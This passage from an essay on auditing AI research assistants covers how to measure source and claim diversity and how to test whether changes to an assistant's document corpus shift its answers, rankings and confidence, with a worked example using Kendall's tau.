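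*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) draws on 366,087 citations by 12 AI search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations date from March to May 2025 and come from a platform where people put a question to two models and chose the better answer. Yang studied only the 9 percent of citations that went to news outlets.

| Company | News citations to its top 20 outlets | Outlets cited at least once | Gini coefficient |
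|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 0.83 |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 0.77 |

Google and Perplexity rank differently on the two measures of concentration. Perplexity's models cited many outlets only once or twice, which raised their Gini coefficient even though they drew on far more outlets than Google's did. The coefficient also leaves out outlets that a company's models never cited, the same problem that Kozlowski and colleagues found with reference lists.

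Models from the same company cited similar news outlets, while models from different companies often cited different ones. In the knowledge-distillation experiment, by contrast, models from different companies chose similar papers from the same set. The differences in news citations may therefore come more from what each company's system retrieves than from how its model chooses. Yang had no access to the systems and so couldn't test this.

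Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote their own questions for *Sources of Truth*, which gave them more control. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity and Google's AI Overview 20 English questions about mental health. They asked each question five times as written and five times with the instruction "List your Sources." The ten most cited web domains received 43.6 percent of the English citations. Asking for sources changed the share of each source type by at most 2.1 percentage points.

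The 43.6 percent mostly reflects ChatGPT, which averaged 32 citations per answer, compared with 13 for Google and 10 for Perplexity. ChatGPT therefore supplied 59 percent of the English citations. An auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the share within each answer and then averaging across answers.

Domains are also a crude unit. All of arXiv is one domain, so an alignment assistant that cited 50 preprints by unrelated teams would look completely concentrated. A varied list of sources also isn't necessarily a good one. One question about anxiety medication produced a link to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic.

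Neither audit compared each tool's citations with the relevant pages it could have cited. The audits therefore show which pages the tools cite, but not whether the tools left out better ones.

### Measuring claims instead of citations

Two assistants can cite different sources and still tell the user the same things. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, therefore measured the variety of claims. They gave 27 models 200 different requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall. They split the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of claims with the formula used for the effective number of sources.

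The most diverse model, GPT-5, had an average effective number of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 pages from a Google search. Web search was at least 18.7 percent more diverse than any of the models. Retrieval added about 657 to an average of about 940 for models working from memory. Newer models were mostly more diverse than older ones, but larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

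Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, so a model could raise its score by making varied mistakes. They also varied which retrieved paragraphs the models saw, which may account for some of the gain from retrieval. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models may have closed the gap with search. The topics were well known, so the figures may not apply to a technical field with a small literature.

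Web search isn't the only possible standard. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compare a model's output with its training data. They choose an attribute *h*, such as how positive a book review is, and say that the model has narrowed if

$$\text{Dispersion}\big(h(x)\mid x\sim P_{\text{gen}}\big)<\text{Dispersion}\big(h(x)\mid x\sim P_{\text{src}}\big)$$

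Here *P*<sub>src</sub> is the distribution of the human-written source data, *P*<sub>gen</sub> is the distribution of the model's output, and dispersion is a measure of spread such as entropy.

Wu and colleagues tested for narrowing by comparing Goodreads readers' reviews of 742 books with reviews written by language models. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the books' average sentiment spanned the whole scale in readers' reviews but was mostly above 0.85 in those by Llama 2's chat model. Neither making the sampling more random nor asking the model to write as a particular person solved the problem. In programming, some of the narrowing was useful because the models favoured correct and efficient code.

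Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers had to guess that it included the Goodreads reviews. The definition also misses bias already in the corpus. Suppose 90 percent of a corpus's documents on sycophancy favour one remedy, and a model recommends that remedy 90 percent of the time. By this definition, the model hasn't narrowed anything, even if the corpus leaves out most work on other remedies.

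*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) identifies post-training as the most consistently found cause of narrower output. An assistant that searches a balanced corpus could therefore still give narrow answers, so an audit has to examine the corpus and the model separately.

### Taking an inventory of the corpus

An auditor of an alignment assistant should start by counting what is in its index. The auditor records each document's source type, date, topic and institution, and whether the index has the full text or only the abstract. Counting chunks as well as documents shows how much text each source contributes. The auditor also groups different versions of the same work, so that each work counts only once.

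The type of evidence in the index matters too. Silva and Oduro surveyed conference papers on AI safety and found that 93.8 percent relied on automated metrics, while about 1 percent studied people. An index could have a good mix of forum posts, preprints and conference papers and still contain almost nothing on how users respond to a sycophantic chatbot.

To estimate what is missing, the auditor can run two separate searches outside the index. Suppose one finds 60 relevant papers, the other finds 50, and 30 appear in both. If the searches are independent, the second one found about half of all the relevant papers, since it found half of those in the first. The total is then about

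$$\frac{60\times50}{30}=100$$

An index with 40 of these papers would cover about 40 percent of the literature. Real searches tend to find the same prominent papers, which makes the estimated total too low, so the true coverage is probably below 40 percent.

### Choosing the questions

The auditor should choose the questions before seeing any results and include both settled and contested ones. The auditor can then use the settled questions to check whether a change to the corpus makes the assistant less accurate, and the contested ones to check whether the change affects which side the assistant takes.

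Navaie's pilot suggests that independent replications are rare in alignment, so settled questions are hard to find. It is safer to ask what a particular study reported, such as whether people in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' preference datasets chose the more agreeable answer more often. Whether preference data are a major cause of sycophancy belongs on the list of contested questions.

The audit should include some settled questions whose answers appear in only one source type. If the assistant still answers them after the auditor removes that source type, it may have memorised the answers in training or found another way to reach the documents.

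### Swapping the corpus

In a corpus swap, the auditor changes the corpus but keeps the model, question and instructions fixed. In the closest published experiment, *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) expanded an index of general web pages from one part of a web collection to all seven. The model answered each of 400 factual questions twice with each version of the index.

The repeated answers are essential because a language model may change its answer even when nothing else has changed. Another model judged whether two answers meant the same thing. Answers from different indexes disagreed 21.1 percent of the time, but answers from the same index already disagreed 10.9 percent of the time. The larger index therefore accounts for only the difference:

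$$\text{excess disagreement}=21.1\%-10.9\%\approx10\text{ points}$$

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so an operator who checked accuracy alone would have missed most of the change. Some answers got worse, some improved, and many changed from one answer that didn't match the reference to another that didn't match it either. For one question about a television series, the answer changed from a "don't know" response to the right actress's name. A changed answer is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove harm.

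Ning and Li's result also gives a rough idea of how many questions an audit needs. With 400 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 7 to 13 points. With 40 similar questions, it would be about three times as wide, or roughly 0 to 20 points, and the auditor could barely distinguish the effect from zero.

Removing documents is a valid test of the corpus only if the assistant can't find them elsewhere. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, tested an assistant that research groups can run on their own computers. They removed the source papers for questions it had answered correctly and turned off its internet access, so it couldn't look them up. The assistant then declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions with two of the three models, and about eight in ten with the third.

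A swap can also change how much the assistant searches. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compares four sources of text, including an outdated copy of Wikipedia and a noisy web collection without Wikipedia, and reports that models searched more when the retrieved text was noisy. An auditor should record the number of searches, since reading more documents, of any type, might itself change the assistant's answer.

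Removing a whole source type is the simplest swap, but varying its share gives more information. The auditor could fix the number of passages the assistant receives and make forum posts 0, 25, 50, 75 and then 100 percent of them. If the recommendation changes steadily with the forum share, that is better evidence of an effect than a difference between only two settings.

### Measuring answers, priorities and confidence

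The auditor can check the assistant's answers using excess disagreement, along with accuracy on the settled questions. To check its priorities, the auditor asks the assistant to rank the same options under each corpus and compares the rankings.

To test whether a type of source affects the assistant's confidence, the auditor compares the probabilities the assistant gives for the same claim with and without those sources. Suppose it gives a probability of 85 percent that preference data are a major cause of sycophancy when it has access to forum posts, and 70 percent when it doesn't. If reruns under the same conditions usually differ by only 3 points, the posts probably raised its confidence. This would be a fault if the posts repeated one experiment, but not if they reported several independent ones.

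The same comparisons should include runs with no documents. If the assistant makes the same recommendation without reading anything, it probably learned that preference in training, and changing the index may have little effect on it. For two-sided claims, a developer could also use Xiao and colleagues' method to estimate what the whole candidate pool supports.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant ranks five research agendas by how promising they are. The auditor runs it twice with the full corpus and once without forum posts, and gets these invented results:

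| Rank | Full corpus | Full corpus, rerun | Without forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundations | Foundations | Interpretability |
| 2 | Interpretability | Interpretability | Red-teaming |
| 3 | Red-teaming | Preference training | Preference training |
| 4 | Preference training | Red-teaming | Foundations |
| 5 | Governance | Governance | Governance |

Five agendas make ten pairs. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by subtracting the pairs in the opposite order from those in the same order, then dividing by the total number of pairs:

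$$\tau=\frac{\text{same order}-\text{opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Removing forum posts reverses three of the ten pairs, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The rerun reverses one pair, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. An auditor who skipped the rerun would blame the corpus for all three reversals, although about one of them could be ordinary variation.

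Tau weights every pair equally, but users care most about the top of the list. The rerun only swapped the third and fourth agendas, while removing forum posts changed the assistant's first choice.

These three runs are still too few to show that forum posts made a difference. Of the 120 ways to order five agendas, 29 reverse three or fewer pairs relative to the original ranking. A random ranking therefore has a 24 percent chance of agreeing with the original at least as well as the no-forum ranking does.

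More runs solve this problem. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. If forum posts have no effect, there is a 1 in 126 (0.8 percent) chance that the split between runs with and without them shows the biggest difference. With three runs of each kind, there are only ten possible splits, so even the clearest result would occur by chance 10 percent of the time.

Suppose the difference holds up over more runs. It could still have two simpler explanations:

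- **The corpus is smaller.** The auditor can test this by removing the same amount of text at random. If that reverses about one pair, as a rerun does, size isn't the reason.
- **The mix of topics has changed.** All three reversals involve foundations, and Kirchner and colleagues found that most work on foundations was on the forum. Removing the forum therefore removes much of the topic as well.

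To separate the effect of source from that of topic, the auditor can remove the forum posts while keeping the mix of topics fixed. In the earlier illustration, 65 percent of the documents were theoretical, but only 141 of the 707 arXiv papers were. Keeping those 141 and a random 76 of the experimental papers would leave a corpus that is still 65 percent theoretical. The auditor would compare it with a random 217 documents from the full corpus. If foundations returned to first place, the mix of topics was the likely reason for its fall. If it stayed in fourth place, something else about the forum posts probably mattered, such as their length or how confidently they are written.

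### Comparing the assistant with experts

Repeated runs show whether the assistant's ranking depends on forum posts, but not which ranking is better. An auditor also needs a null baseline, as in the knowledge-distillation experiment, and experts who rank the same options without seeing the assistant's choices. *Writing literature reviews with AI* points out that producing a good review with AI requires expertise that comes from reading the literature, the very work the AI was supposed to spare people. Most users therefore can't do the expert ranking themselves.

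The experts should come from several communities, such as forum writers, company researchers, machine learning academics, and people who study ethics or psychology. Every expert should complete the same tasks, so that one person's views don't dominate.

Suppose forum researchers rank the agendas as foundations, interpretability, red-teaming, governance and preference training. Conference researchers put interpretability first, followed by red-teaming, preference training, governance and foundations. The assistant's agreement with each group would be:

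| Assistant's corpus | Tau with forum researchers | Tau with conference researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Without forum posts | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The assistant mostly repeats the priorities of the community whose papers it reads. If the auditor averaged the two groups' views into a single standard, foundations would land in the middle, which neither group supports. The auditor can more usefully report the disagreement and ask both groups what evidence would change their minds.

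### Telling harmful narrowing from justified selection

An assistant has to leave things out, and leaving out a weak or repeated source can improve its answer. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) argue in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that a standard answer is often appropriate. They are more concerned when the user wants to explore alternatives, when many users get the same few examples, or when other valid answers are hard to find.

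The most direct check is to give the assistant the documents it left out and repeat the question. If it omitted five forum posts about an experiment it had already cited, its answer shouldn't change much. If it omitted the only failed replication of that experiment, its confidence in the result should fall. Better retrieval won't fix an assistant that ignores the replication even after reading it.

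The auditor can also ask experts to judge the methods of the included and omitted studies without showing them each study's results or where it appeared. If the omitted studies are clearly weaker, leaving them out was reasonable. If they are just as good but mostly come from one source type, the selection needs some other justification.

Asking the assistant for alternatives helps locate the cause of narrowing. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models ten times to write about a well-known person in some profession, the models named only 1.9 to 4 different valid people on average. All the models named more when the prompt asked for different people. If an assistant lists several good remedies for sycophancy only when asked for them, it has the knowledge, and changing its default answer may be enough. If it can't list them even then, they may be missing from its corpus. The auditor should check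 that the alternatives are real, because some models gave many invalid names when asked for more.

### Why equal weights aren't neutral

If an auditor gives every source type the same weight, the result depends on how the auditor draws the categories. With four categories (forums, preprints, company websites and journals), forums get 25 percent of the weight. If the auditor counts the Alignment Forum and LessWrong separately, forums get 40 percent, although the documents are the same.

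Giving each type of source equal weight can also make individual documents count very differently. The Alignment Research Dataset began with 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 23 books, so each book would count as much as 93 posts.

Weighting by paper count or citations isn't neutral either. Judging by Strauss and colleagues' figures, citation weights would favour companies and paper counts would favour universities, though Google DeepMind published more papers than any university in the study.

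It is more useful for an auditor to try several reasonable weightings and report which conclusions change than to look for the one correct weighting. In the worked example, interpretability ranks above red-teaming, preference training and governance whether or not forum posts are included. Only the position of foundations depends on them, and the assistant could tell the user so.

### What an operator should disclose

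Yang couldn't find the cause of the citation patterns from outside the systems, and Nguyen and colleagues couldn't identify the models behind the free products they tested. An operator can make an outside audit possible by publishing:

- the number of documents and chunks from each source type, and the date of the newest document
- the rules for including documents, and the main kinds of work they exclude
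- which documents the index holds only as abstracts
- the model's name and the date when its training data end
- any ranking rule that favours recent, popular or highly cited work
- for each answer, the searches it ran and the documents it retrieved, opened and cited
- the results of any corpus swaps, along with the variation between repeated runs

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review limited to peer-reviewed research, is a good example of disclosure. It says that it leaves out preprints, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and may therefore miss important work, so readers can look for that work elsewhere.

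Ning and Li also recommend testing a rebuilt index as carefully as a new version of the model, because a chatbot's advice can change when its documents are updated, even if its name, instructions and model stay the same.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for **broader indexes**, at least for finding relevant work. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' test, Claude Code found about five times as many articles on the Spanish plume once it had a library login. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval increased the variety of claims most for countries with varied search results. The correlation was 0.73, but it comes from only 13 groups of topics and doesn't prove cause and effect.

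Simply adding more text is less useful. In Ning and Li's experiment, an index seven times larger didn't make the model more accurate, and the model did slightly better with no retrieval. For an alignment assistant, the full text of a few hundred relevant journal articles would probably help more than millions of general web pages.

Xiao and Yu found that an instruction to search for counterevidence made some models much more accurate but made MiniMax M2.5 less accurate. When they told models to open at least one source for each possible answer, the accuracy of Qwen3-Next barely changed, although the first instruction had improved it. An operator should therefore test the exact instruction on the model it uses.

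The search tool may also fail to carry out the instruction. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) reports that removing the word "disproving" from requests to an embedding model often barely changed the scores, so a request for evidence disproving a claim could easily return evidence for it. Fine-tuning made the model respond strongly to the word, but the words that named the topic then had almost no influence. Searching directly for the opposite claim, such as "counterfactual prompting increases sycophancy", may work better.

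**Diversified ranking** changes which documents come first, for example by limiting how many passages can come from one document or source type. The experiments on search order support it indirectly, since moving one document to the top changed many agents' answers. But a quota for each source type can force irrelevant documents into the results, and it brings back the problem of choosing the categories. Limiting passages about the same experiment avoids both problems and reduces double counting.

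**Source labels** are easy to add and help a careful user check an answer, but there is less reason to expect them to change what an assistant concludes. In Schuster and colleagues' test, a second copy of a social media user's table outweighed a government agency's label. Labels may not change what users prefer, either. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no detectable link between outlet quality and which answer people chose. The platform didn't show quality ratings, so clear labels might have more effect.

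Adding a second company's model helps less than one might expect, since different models tend to favour the same papers. After applying any remedy, the operator should repeat the corpus swaps and check accuracy on the settled questions. A remedy that makes recommendations depend less on forum posts isn't an improvement if the assistant also gets more of those questions wrong.
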